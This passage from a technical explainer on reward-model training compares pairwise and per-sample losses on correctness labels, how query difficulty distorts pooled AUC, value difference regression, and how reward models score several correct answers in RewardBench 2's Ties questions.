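If each answer to a query is correct independently with probability 0.9 (the pass rate), the probability that four samples contain no usable pair is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or 66%.

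| Pass rate | Queries without a pair, N = 4 | Average pairs per query, N = 4 | Queries without a pair, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.0 | under 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 2.25 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 1.08 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 0.12 | 85% |

The figures are the same if the pass and failure rates are swapped, so a query with a pass rate of 0.1 is as likely to be unusable as one with a pass rate of 0.9. Real datasets also contain queries of very different difficulty, which increases the share that is unusable. For example, if the generator always solves nine queries out of ten and never solves the tenth, the average pass rate is 0.9 but the set contains no pairs. With four samples per query and an average pass rate of 0.9, the expected share of unusable queries is therefore at least 66%.

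Sampling more answers helps with queries of medium difficulty but does little for very easy or very hard ones. The per-sample loss uses every answer, regardless of the query's difficulty.

Four correct answers to one query show mainly that the query is easy for this generator. They do not show directly how to tell a right answer to that query from a wrong one, which is all that best-of-N needs, so it does not follow that pairwise training at a pass rate of 0.9 wastes two-thirds of the relevant information. The four answers can still help indirectly, because the network shares its weights across queries and learns from them what correct work looks like. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

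### Answers that appear in several pairs

Building every possible pair changes how much each answer counts. Under query A, the one incorrect answer, 15, appears in three pairs, while the correct answers, 11, 13 and 17, appear in one each. If all four scores start at 0, each pair contributes a gradient of size 0.5 to both of its answers, which adds up to 1.5 for the incorrect answer and 0.5 for each correct one. Under the per-sample loss, all four answers have a gradient of size 0.5.

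In general, each correct answer appears in N − k pairs and each incorrect answer in k, so each answer of the rarer kind gets more weight. Within a query, pairwise training's upward gradients on correct answers always equal in total its downward gradients on incorrect ones. The per-sample gradients for query A do not balance at the start, because three push upward and only one pushes downward. The net upward push, which pairwise training lacks, moves the scores towards the pass rate of 0.75.

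Pairwise training also changes how much weight each query gets. If each query has 100 answers, a query with 50 correct answers produces 2,500 pairs, and a query with one correct answer produces 99. If the program shuffles all pairs together, the first query has about 25 times as much influence as the second. One pass through the shuffled pairs also shows the model the same answer many times, which weakens the protection against overfitting that engineers expect from a single pass.

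Lambert describes how OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, an early assistant trained on human rankings. Labellers ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI treated the pairs as separate training examples, the reward model overfitted. OpenAI therefore put all pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so that each prompt counted once. For query A, averaging cuts the starting gradient on 15 from 1.5 to 0.5 and the gradient on each correct answer to 0.17. The answer 15 still counts as much as the three correct answers together. Grouping also saves computation, because the network can score each answer once and reuse the score in all of its pairs.

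Another option is to use each answer in only one pair. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) turns right and wrong test responses into comparisons by random pairing, and shows that the outcomes then follow the Bradley-Terry model and are independent of one another. Independence simplifies the statistics, but using each answer only once discards useful comparisons. If a program splits the four answers to query A into two pairs, one pairs 15 with a correct answer and the other, with two correct answers, is useless, so only one of the three possible comparisons remains.

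### Pairwise losses and pairwise judges

Papers use "pairwise" for two kinds of model. A reward model trained with the pairwise loss reads and scores one answer at a time, and needs pairs only during training. A pairwise judge reads the query and two answers together and picks one, so it needs a pair every time it runs.

Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for such a judge from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. A general language model reads a question and two assistants' answers, then has to write a short explanation followed by A, B or C, where C means a tie. A tie doesn't distinguish two right answers from two wrong ones.

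Scoring 100 answers with a reward model takes 100 passes through the network. Comparing every pair with a judge takes 4,950 judgments, although a knockout tournament needs only 99. Scores always produce a consistent order, and swapping two answers changes the probability from σ(d) to exactly 1 − σ(d). A judge guarantees neither property. It can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its verdict when two answers are swapped, despite an instruction against this in the MT-Bench prompt. However, a judge can compare two solutions line by line and find the step where they differ, whereas a reward model must score each solution without seeing the other.

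The name "outcome reward model" causes a similar confusion. Lambert traces much of it to papers that used the name for models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. He counts these as ordinary Bradley-Terry models, because the loss determines what the score means, regardless of where the labels came from.

### The distance between two answers

The gradient with respect to the scores depends only on the gap, but the change in the network's weights also depends on how the two answers differ. For the weights w of the scalar head, the gradient is (σ(d) − 1)(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of the correct and incorrect answers. Its size is

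(1 − σ(d)) · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The size of the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two answers' hidden states. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) argues that this distance distorts training. Suppose the model ranks two pairs wrongly by the same margin, d = −1. If the hidden states are 10 apart in one pair and 0.5 apart in the other, the gradients have sizes 7.3 and 0.37, a twentyfold difference for the same prediction error.

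This formula is exact only for the scalar head. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit by assuming that small changes in the weights have similar effects on answers with similar hidden states. If this holds, a close pair must produce a small update, but a distant pair need not produce a large one. In their measurements, the gradient did grow with distance within each group of pairs that had nearly equal score gaps.

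They also found that reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients of the four categories in RewardBench, a test set of preference pairs. A typical safety pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful reply, and the two texts have little in common. In a reasoning pair, the incorrect answer may differ from the correct one by only a single logical error. Correctness labels produce many pairs of this kind.

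Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by μ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖, where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches. Close pairs gain weight and distant pairs lose it, while the average weight stays near 1. Xie and colleagues tested it with two small language models and two preference datasets:

| Language model | Training data | Reasoning accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning accuracy, NormBT |
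|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.41% | 80.71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 71.70% | 76.93% |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.46% | 80.71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 67.05% | 74.60% |

Averaged over all four categories, the gains were smaller, between 1.2 and 1.7 points, and Llama trained on Skywork lost about 2 points on chat and 1 on safety. The running average was essential, as gemma's reasoning accuracy on Unified-Feedback fell to 65.04% without it. Another benchmark, which includes questions with known answers, showed only slight gains of 1.6 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 0.8 on math, 0.2 on the science test GPQA and almost nothing on code. The large gains on RewardBench may therefore be partly due to the particular pairs it contains.

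Switching to the per-sample loss would not remove the effect of distance. If both answers have a score of 0, each has a predicted probability of 0.5, and their per-sample gradients for w are −0.5h₁ and 0.5h₂. These add up to −0.5(h₁ − h₂), which is the pairwise gradient at equal scores, so the sum also vanishes as the hidden states approach each other. At other scores, the two gradients differ because the per-sample loss also moves the level of both scores. Xie and colleagues compared NormBT only with other forms of pairwise training, so their experiments do not show whether the pairwise or per-sample loss works better on nearly identical answers.

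## When the model learns how hard the query is

A reward model can lower the per-sample loss by learning which queries are easy, without learning which answers are right. This doesn't lower the pairwise loss, because an offset added to the score of every answer to a query cancels when two of those answers are compared. Knowing that a query is easy doesn't help with best-of-N selection, since all N answers respond to the same query.

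### A model that ignores the answer

Suppose a model outputs the pass rate of the query whatever the answer says. It gives 0.75 to all four answers to query A and 0.25 to all four answers to query B. If it output 0.5 for everything, its average log loss would be 0.693. With the pass rates, the average loss on each query is

(3 × 0.288 + 1 × 1.386) / 4 = 0.562

where 0.288 is −log 0.75, the loss on the three answers with the commoner label, and 1.386 is −log 0.25, the loss on the fourth. The model has removed 19% of the loss and still can't tell 23 from 21. If the pass rates were 0.9 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.325, less than half the starting value. Making the training set half correct and half incorrect doesn't prevent this: queries A and B together already have four correct answers and four incorrect ones.

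The usual way of collecting data gives the model many chances to learn pass rates. In a training set like that of Cobbe and colleagues, each problem's text appears 100 times, and the average of its labels is the pass rate.

However, a model that has learned only the pass rates can still lower its loss. On query A, its gradient (prediction minus label) is −0.25 for each of the three correct answers and 0.75 for the incorrect answer, 15. These add up to zero, so training doesn't push the query's scores up or down together, but it still raises the scores of the correct answers and lowers the score of 15. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each score ends up at the answer's logit, which reflects the query's difficulty without changing the ranking within the query.

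A correctly learned offset is therefore harmless for best-of-N. But a model with limited capacity may get worse at telling answers apart because it also learns difficulty, and a model that can't represent difficulty may attribute it to features of the answers. A poorly chosen metric can hide both problems.

### Pooled and within-query metrics

The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A pooled AUC compares answers from anywhere in the test set, while a within-query AUC compares only answers to the same query, so it equals within-query accuracy with ties counted as half.

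The pass-rate model does well on the pooled version. Queries A and B give 16 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer:

| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 | correct answer scores higher | 9 |
| A | A | 3 | tie | 1.5 |
| B | B | 3 | tie | 1.5 |
| B | A | 1 | incorrect answer scores higher | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 12/16, or 0.75, but the AUC within each query is 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers are correct for one question and one is correct for the other. A score that depends only on the question has a pooled AUC of 0.90.

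Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUC as a weighted average:

pooled AUC = λ × (within-query AUC) + (1 − λ) × (between-query AUC)

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same query. For A and B, λ is 6/16, the within-query AUC is 0.5 and the between-query AUC is 9/10, so the pooled AUC is again 0.75. λ shrinks as the number of queries in the test set grows. With 1,000 queries and equal numbers of answers to each, it is at most 0.001, so the pooled AUC consists almost entirely of comparisons between answers to different queries, which best-of-N never makes.

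A pooled AUC can also make a good ranker look bad. Suppose query A has three correct answers and one incorrect answer, and query B has one correct and three incorrect. A model scores correct answers 0 and incorrect ones −1 under A, and 5 and 4 under B. It ranks correct answers above incorrect ones within each query, but its pooled AUC is only 7/16, or 0.44. Models trained with the pairwise loss are especially prone to this because the loss leaves each query's score offset arbitrary.

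Bulut tested how far problem difficulty could explain a published result. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's internal state whether its solution would be correct. Their AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes after only four tokens. Bulut's reconstruction of one such probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849 after four tokens but 0.496 within problems. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a difficulty estimate that didn't use the solution's text had an AUC of 0.873. In a separate test on two small models, Bulut used only information available before the model started writing: the problem's difficulty level and topic, a few counts such as its length, and which model would attempt it. The AUC was 0.83, but on only 17 held-out problems.

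A predictor can reach a decent AUC when all it knows about a task is which benchmark it comes from. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicted whether AI systems would solve a task from estimates of each system's ability and each task's difficulty. When every task was assigned the average difficulty of its benchmark, the AUC was 0.806. But these estimates ranked no pair of tasks within a benchmark correctly, because both tasks always had the same estimated difficulty.

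Real scores usually carry some information of both kinds. Zhou and colleagues tested how well a language model's certainty about each next token, averaged over a response, predicts whether the response is correct. They tested five models with four measures of certainty. Averaged over three benchmarks, every measure was better for every model at identifying the questions the model usually gets right than at identifying the right responses to a single question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question.

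The difference can lead to poor choices between responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used a language model to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. Coarse scores contributed to this by producing ties in 67% of the comparisons.

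These probes, certainty measures and judges were not reward models trained on correctness labels, so they show how misleading a pooled figure can be, but not how much of a correctness reward model's score reflects difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) comes closer, with 15 verifier models tested in three domains. The verifiers accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, but how often they rejected incorrect ones showed no consistent trend. If easy problems merely raised all scores by the same amount, the verifiers should also have accepted more incorrect answers to them, so a query offset alone doesn't explain the pattern.

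### What learning the level does to the ranking

To find out whether learning a query's general level makes a model worse at ranking, researchers can train the same model with and without it. Squared error makes this simple. If eⱼ is the score minus the rating for answer j, and ē is the average error over the query's n answers, then

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē²

The first term on the right depends only on differences between answers to the same query. The second is the squared gap between the average score and the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained small reward models on helpfulness ratings with both terms and with the first term alone, using five random seeds for each setting. They then measured how often the models put two responses to the same prompt in the right order:

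| Training data | Model size | Accuracy with the average | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.6 billion parameters | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| HelpSteer | 1.7 billion parameters | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1.7 billion parameters | 68.1% | 65.0% |

On HelpSteer, learning the average lowered accuracy by 0.8 points at both sizes, as expected if capacity is limited. On HelpSteer2, it raised accuracy by 3.1 points. One difference is that HelpSteer's ratings vary much more from prompt to prompt than HelpSteer2's, which hardly vary, so there was little prompt-level difficulty to learn from HelpSteer2. But this doesn't explain why the average helped there. Even when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski shuffled the averages among the HelpSteer2 prompts, making them wrong, accuracy was 66.4%, higher than without any average. Retraining the same configuration also changed the order of 15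 to 19% of pairs. In these experiments, learning the level seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all.

The HelpSteer models trained with the average were better at a different task, choosing the best 30% of responses across all prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses they chose had a mean rating 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those chosen by the models trained without the average. The better training target therefore depends on whether the user will compare answers within a query or across queries.

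### Regressing on rewards or on differences

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a mathematical account of when each approach ranks better. They assume that the expected reward of answer y to query x has two parts:

r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x)

The learner chooses from a fixed class of functions, which contains f. The offset b(x) can be anything, and the class may be unable to represent it. The data consist of m queries with n answers each, and every answer has a numerical reward with some random noise. The two methods fit the same rewards:

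- Value regression minimises the average of [f(x, yⱼ) − rⱼ]² over all answers.
- Value difference regression minimises the average of [(f(x, yⱼ) − f(x, yₖ)) − (rⱼ − rₖ)]² over all pairs of answers to the same query.

Up to a constant factor, the second loss is the within-query term that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated.

Lee and colleagues then subtract the average over each query's answers from both the learned function and the true one, and bound the difference that remains. This is the part of the error that affects the choice between answers. In the table, R is the largest possible reward and σ² is the noise variance. The misspecification ε is the average squared error of the best function in the class at predicting the full reward, including the offset.

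| Class of functions | Bound for value regression | Bound for value difference regression |
|---|---|---|
| K candidates, none larger than M | 2ε + [(M² + MR)/m + σ²/(mn)] log(K/δ) | [M²/m + (σ² + MR)/(mn)] log(K/δ) |
| Linear in d features | ε + ε₁d/m + ε₂d/m² + σ²d/(mn) + R²α²d/(mn)² | σ²d′/(mn) + R²α′²d′/(mn)² |

The bounds leave out constant factors and hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The linear ones also leave out logarithms of 1/δ and hold only with enough queries.

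With a finite list of candidates, the bound for value regression includes a term 2ε that more data can't remove. Differencing eliminates this term, even if ε comes entirely from an offset that doesn't affect which answer is best. Differencing also divides the term MR by the total number of answers, mn, instead of by the number of queries, m. This matters when an offset makes the rewards much larger than the differences between answers. The M²/m term remains in both bounds because more answers to the same queries provide little information about new queries.

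In the linear case, neither value regression nor differencing is always better. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ describe how the misspecification interacts with the features, and both vanish when ε is zero. The remaining difference depends on the features. Value regression uses all d features, whereas differencing uses only the d′ independent directions in which answers to the same query differ. The numbers α, for the features, and α′, for their differences, grow when an important direction is rare in the data.

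One of the paper's examples has a single query and a single feature, which equals 2 for a rare answer and 1 for the common one. If the rare answer makes up 1% of the samples, α² is about 3.9, while α′² is about 50 because few pairs contain both answers. The advantage is reversed in another example, where a feature that is present for only 1% of queries, and is the same for all their answers, makes α² about 50 and α′² only 2. When ε is zero, value regression's main noise term is no larger than differencing's in a sharper form of the bound.

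#### A case in which value regression picks the wrong answer

Upper bounds can't prove that one method does worse, so Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression fails. With the largest possible reward set to 8, their numbers are:

| Query | Reward of answer 1 | Reward of answer 2 | Share of samples that are answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 6 | 1/4 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |

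Answer 1 is better by 1 under both queries, which are equally common. The learner has two candidate functions that ignore the query. One gives answer 1 a value of 1 and answer 2 a value of 0, so the difference is correct. The other gives them 2.5 and 4.5, their average rewards in the data. Answer 2 has the higher average only because most of its samples come from the query with high rewards.

The average squared error is 18 for the correct candidate and 6.75 for the other, so value regression selects the function that scores answer 2 higher on every query. This loses 1 point of reward per query, an eighth of the maximum. More data makes the mistake more likely, and with 100 queries its probability is at least 99.98%. Value difference regression identifies the correct candidate as soon as its sample contains one query with both answers.

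The same reversal can happen with correctness labels and log loss. Suppose long answers are correct 90% of the time on easy queries and 20% on hard ones, while short answers are correct 80% and 10% of the time. The generator writes long answers to a quarter of the easy queries and three-quarters of the hard ones. If the two kinds of query are equally common, 37.5% of long answers and 62.5% of short answers are correct overall. A reward model that could detect only length would learn these probabilities from the per-sample loss and score short answers 1.02 higher than long ones. Trained on pairs, it would score long answers 0.81 higher, because the odds of being correct are 2.25 times higher for a long answer on both kinds of query.

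A language model can often detect from the query that it is hard, and then it doesn't need to use the answer's length as a proxy for difficulty. The risk that it will rely on length is greatest when the scorer is simple, such as a linear head on a frozen network, or when the text gives little sign of the difficulty.

Differencing removes only errors that are the same for every answer to a query. Lee and colleagues prove that when the misspecification can also depend on the answer, every learning method has a worst case in which its regret (the reward lost by not choosing the best answer) is at least of order √(Cε). C is larger when some answers are rare in the data.

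#### The synthetic test

To see both effects, Lee and colleagues simulated data with 200 queries and 8 answers to each. The possible answers were the eight corners of a cube. The reward depended on which of two opposite faces an answer was on, and the better face varied with the query. For each query, most samples came from one face, and each sample had probability q of coming from the other. When q is 0.02, about 85% of queries have all eight samples on one face and so offer no comparison between faces.

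The table shows the regret of value regression minus that of value difference regression, so a negative number means value regression did better. The offset size is relative to a typical reward of 1.

| Chance of the rarer face, q | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 0.1 | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.198 |
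| 0.5 | −0.0001 | 0.000 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

Without an offset, value regression had lower regret in all eight simulated problems at every value of q. Its advantage was tiny except at q = 0, where differencing cannot learn which face is better. A moderate offset reversed the result, and large offsets made value regression much worse. The linear model in these simulations could not represent the offset at all, which is a harsher condition than a large network that reads the query would face.

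#### The test on language-model responses

A second experiment used 1,000 prompts from seven collections, including math, code and general chat. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models supplied the numerical rewards. Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers on the frozen hidden states for 800 of the prompts, using 2 to 512 labelled responses per prompt. Each scorer then chose one of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts.

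With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, differencing had significantly lower regret for all three reward sources. With 512, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. Many correctness datasets have far fewer answers per query; the Qualcomm work on phone-class devices, for example, used 16.

Two of the three models that supplied the rewards were trained on pairwise preferences, so their scores contain arbitrary offsets, which should favour differencing. Yet the largest reduction, 24.0%, came with ArmoRM, which was trained on ratings of single responses. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of offsets from other possible causes.

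Lee and colleagues also compared squared error on numerical values with a pairwise log loss for guiding a search through the steps of math solutions. With a linear head, the pairwise version solved 16 of 100 competition problems and the squared-error version solved 15. With a small neural network as the head, the pairwise version solved 13 and the squared-error version 10. Each figure comes from a single search run, so differences this small are weak evidence.

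The theory covers only squared loss, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for logistic losses such as Bradley-Terry. The length example shows that the reversal can occur with log loss, but it doesn't show how fast the errors shrink. Difficulty may also affect correctness labels differently, because adding a fixed offset to every probability would push some of them outside the range from 0 to 1.

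### Balancing, centring and better reporting

One remedy is to balance the labels within each query, either by sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers or by weighting them. For query A, the incorrect answer gets a weight of 1/2 and each correct one 1/6. Every query then has a balanced pass rate of 0.5, so a model that ignores the answer can't get its loss below 0.693.

If π is the query's original pass rate, balancing changes the best score from the answer's logit l to l − log(π/(1 − π)). This subtracts 1.10 from every score under query A and adds 1.10 to every score under query B. The ranking within each query stays the same, but the sigmoid of the score no longer gives the probability of being correct. A score of 0 now means the answer's probability of being correct equals the query's pass rate.

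Balancing makes the per-sample loss behave much more like the pairwise loss. With all scores at 0, the gradients under query A are 0.25 for the incorrect answer and 0.08 for each correct one, half of those from pairwise training averaged over the query's pairs. Balancing also excludes the same data as pairwise training, because a query whose answers are all correct or all incorrect can't be balanced.

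There is little direct evidence for balancing within queries. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports a related problem with overall balance. A verifier trained by reinforcement learning on mostly incorrect solutions tended to call every solution incorrect, so the researchers balanced the training set. With overall balance, a model can still use query difficulty as a shortcut, as queries A and B show.

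Centring subtracts the query's average score from each of its answers' scores. Doing this after training can't improve best-of-N, because it leaves the order within each query unchanged. It can also make comparisons across queries worse, because the average it removes can help identify good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred the scores of six released reward models, using separately generated answers to estimate each query's average. They then kept the top 30% of all answers to the HelpSteer queries. Centring lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the same test on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, centring lowered the share of selected answers that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points.

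Centring the errors during training is equivalent to value difference regression, and it can change the ranking that the model learns. In the synthetic test, Lee and colleagues also trained on weighted mixtures of the two losses, and chose the weight by measuring the difference loss on held-out queries. For every q above 0, the result was close to that of the better loss, and the method didn't require knowing the size of the offset. When q was 0, the method failed for the same reason as differencing, since the held-out data contained no comparisons between faces either.

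Reporting within-query accuracy exposes a model that has learned only query difficulty. The two common ways to average it across queries both leave out those whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. Zhou and colleagues weight the remaining queries equally. *LPDS* (2026), which groups variations of the same problem, weights each group by its number of correct-incorrect pairs. Suppose a model's within-query accuracy is 0.9 on a query with 50 correct answers out of 100, and 0.5 on a query with one correct answer out of 100. The equal-weight average is 0.70. The pair-weighted average is 0.88 because the first query has about 25 times as many pairs, so it barely reflects performance on hard queries. Landesberg recommends also reporting how often scores tie and how much of the possible best-of-N improvement the scores achieve.

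## When a query has many correct answers

Within-query accuracy compares correct answers only with incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how a reward model scores two correct answers to the same query. Query A asks for a prime between 10 and 20, so the answers 11, 13 and 17 are all correct and have the same label.

### Two correct answers under each loss

Suppose the correct answers 11 and 17 have scores of 1 and 3. Both have the label 1, so their per-sample gradients are −0.27 and −0.05, and the update raises both scores. The loss does not compare the two scores. They may stay unequal, because once they reach 4 and 8 the losses are only 0.018 and 0.0003, and closing the gap would barely reduce the loss. A gap between the scores of two correct answers shows only that the model gives one a higher probability of being correct.

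A pairwise dataset built from correctness labels leaves this pair out. Both answers still have to outscore 15, but no comparison limits the gap between them. In a preference dataset, a labeller may have to pick a winner, and the effect depends on how the labeller chooses:

- If the choice is a coin flip, the expected pairwise loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. The labels add noise but no bias.
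- If labellers pick the longer of two correct answers 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the longer one scores ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher.

The second case can also cause the model to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. If the model adds 0.85 for length everywhere, a long wrong answer will outscore a short right one whenever the rest of the score separates them by less than 0.85.

Pairwise training can use ties if the labels record them. The simplest way is to count each answer as the winner half the time. The loss then has a gradient of σ(d) − 0.5 with respect to the score gap d, which pulls the gap towards zero. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model often gives tied videos sizeable score gaps. It instead uses a version with a third outcome for ties and a parameter k, greater than 1, that makes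 ties more likely as it grows. In the usual form of this model, the first answer wins with probability e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + k·e^(s₂)). With k = 5, the value in *Reward Lightning*, two answers with equal scores tie with probability 2/3, and each wins with probability 1/6.

Another approach uses the strength of each preference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, sort comparisons by a sign of strength, such as how quickly people chose or how far annotators agreed. Suppose all annotators prefer 11 to 15, with a score gap of d₁, but only a narrow majority prefers 11 to 17, with a gap of d₂. The loss is

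L = −log [e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1)] − log [e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)]

The first term favours a larger gap for the unanimous comparison, and the second is the ordinary pairwise loss for the narrow one. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61 to 83% of the data. But the second term still pushes d₂ above zero, so the model learns a small preference from a tie that a narrow majority happened to break.

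None of these methods sets the level of the scores, so a tie between two right answers gives the same training signal as a tie between two wrong ones.

### What correctness labels leave out

No amount of data labeled only for correctness can teach a reward model which of two correct answers is better written or more useful. If the correct answer is 17, a response that reaches it with a clear proof and one that reaches it with a muddled proof both get the label 1. If the model scores one higher, the difference comes from its confidence that each is correct, which may or may not follow quality.

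In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that a very short answer can be correct but tell the user too little. They trained a reward model to judge each sentence of an answer, given the query and supporting documents, and combined its score with a separate preference model's score. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with each reward alone and with both. GPT-4.1 counted the fully correct answers and compared each answer's usefulness with that of the original model's answer.

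| Reward | Tencent search queries: fully correct, of 94 | Usefulness wins and losses | CRUD queries: fully correct, of 100 | Usefulness wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 48 | – | 66 | – |
| Preference only | 53 | 34, 28 | 76 | 76, 6 |
| Correctness only | 50 | 33, 27 | 84 | 79, 7 |
| Both | 59 | 43, 20 | 86 | 85, 3 |

The combination did best on every measure. The correctness reward alone did about as well on usefulness as the preference reward alone, so in this test the missing information mattered less than expected from the argument. However, the test sets are small, and a single language model judged both qualities.

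### The Ties questions in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how reward models score several correct answers to the same question. In five of the benchmark's six parts, each question has one good response and three bad ones. The sixth, called Ties, has 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. The researchers wrote the questions with help from AI models, generated answers by varying the instructions to a language model, and checked them by hand. According to documentation from Ai2, which maintains the benchmark's code, a question can have more than 20 answers to score.

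The Ties score is a weighted combination of two tests. The first is whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Here are two ways a model might score the answers to query A:

| | 11 | 13 | 17 | 15 (incorrect) | Lowest correct minus incorrect | Spread of correct answers | Tests passed |
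|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | both |
| Model 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | first only |

Best-of-N would succeed with either model. In reinforcement learning, however, model 2 would reward a switch from 17 to 11 far more than a switch from 15 to 17. Malik and colleagues included the second test because such rewards push a policy towards one particular answer more strongly than towards correctness.

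The first test is strict. A query with 7 correct and 10 incorrect answers has 70 correct-incorrect pairs, and a model that misorders just one of them fails the query, even though its within-query accuracy is 98.6%. Neither test depends on the query offset, so a model can pass both even if its scores don't show how likely an answer is to be correct.

For a model trained with the per-sample loss, the result of the second test can depend on whether the test uses scores or probabilities. Suppose two correct answers score 9 and 3 and an incorrect one scores 0. The spread of 6 exceeds the margin of 3, so the model fails. The corresponding probabilities are 0.9999, 0.95 and 0.50, which give a spread of 0.05 and a margin of 0.45, so the model passes. The results differ because the sigmoid compresses differences between scores far from zero.

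#### Results

The table shows some of the highest-scoring models in 2025. The average covers all six parts of the benchmark.

| Model | Average | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
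| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average scored about 9 points below the two LMUnit models on Ties. Larger models seem to do much better on Ties. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a family of reward models on 26 million preference pairs, and the Ties scores of those built on Qwen3 rose from 34.0 with 0.6 billion parameters to 72.9 with 8 billion. An experimental 8-billion-parameter Llama version, trained on additional pairs whose labels the researchers had reversed, scored 83.9 on Ties and 86.5 on average.

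Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models with the pairwise loss. Starting from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the best model scored 62.4 on Ties with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both, close to the 88.3 of their 70-billion-parameter model. Starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same three choices gave 56.1, 57.5 and 60.6. With this second starting model, training for three passes through the data instead of one raised the score from 51.7 to 58.2 at a moderate learning rate but lowered it from 40.3 to 31.1 at a high one. Ties has only 102 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but several of these are much larger. Models trained with the pairwise loss can evidently handle ties well or badly, depending on the data and the starting model. Because none of these models used the per-sample loss, the results don't show whether it would do better.

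Later work often skips these questions. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) excludes them because they are scored differently from the other five parts, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes them as unsuited to its evaluation. In the first study, a judge gives each of four responses a whole number from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counts as an error. That rule is reasonable when only one response is correct, but it would penalise a judge for giving the same mark to two correct answers such as "red" and "green".

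### When most examples are correct

If most training examples are correct, a model can do well on many metrics without learning to detect errors. Ma and colleagues write in one place that 86.86% of the answers in their dataset are correct, but their breakdown shows that this is the percentage of correct sentences. The dataset has 2,133 queries, 8,648 answers and 93,322 sentences, or about 11 sentences per answer. If errors occurred independently in each sentence, only about 22% of answers would have none. Ma and colleagues say that most answers are fully correct, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of answers.

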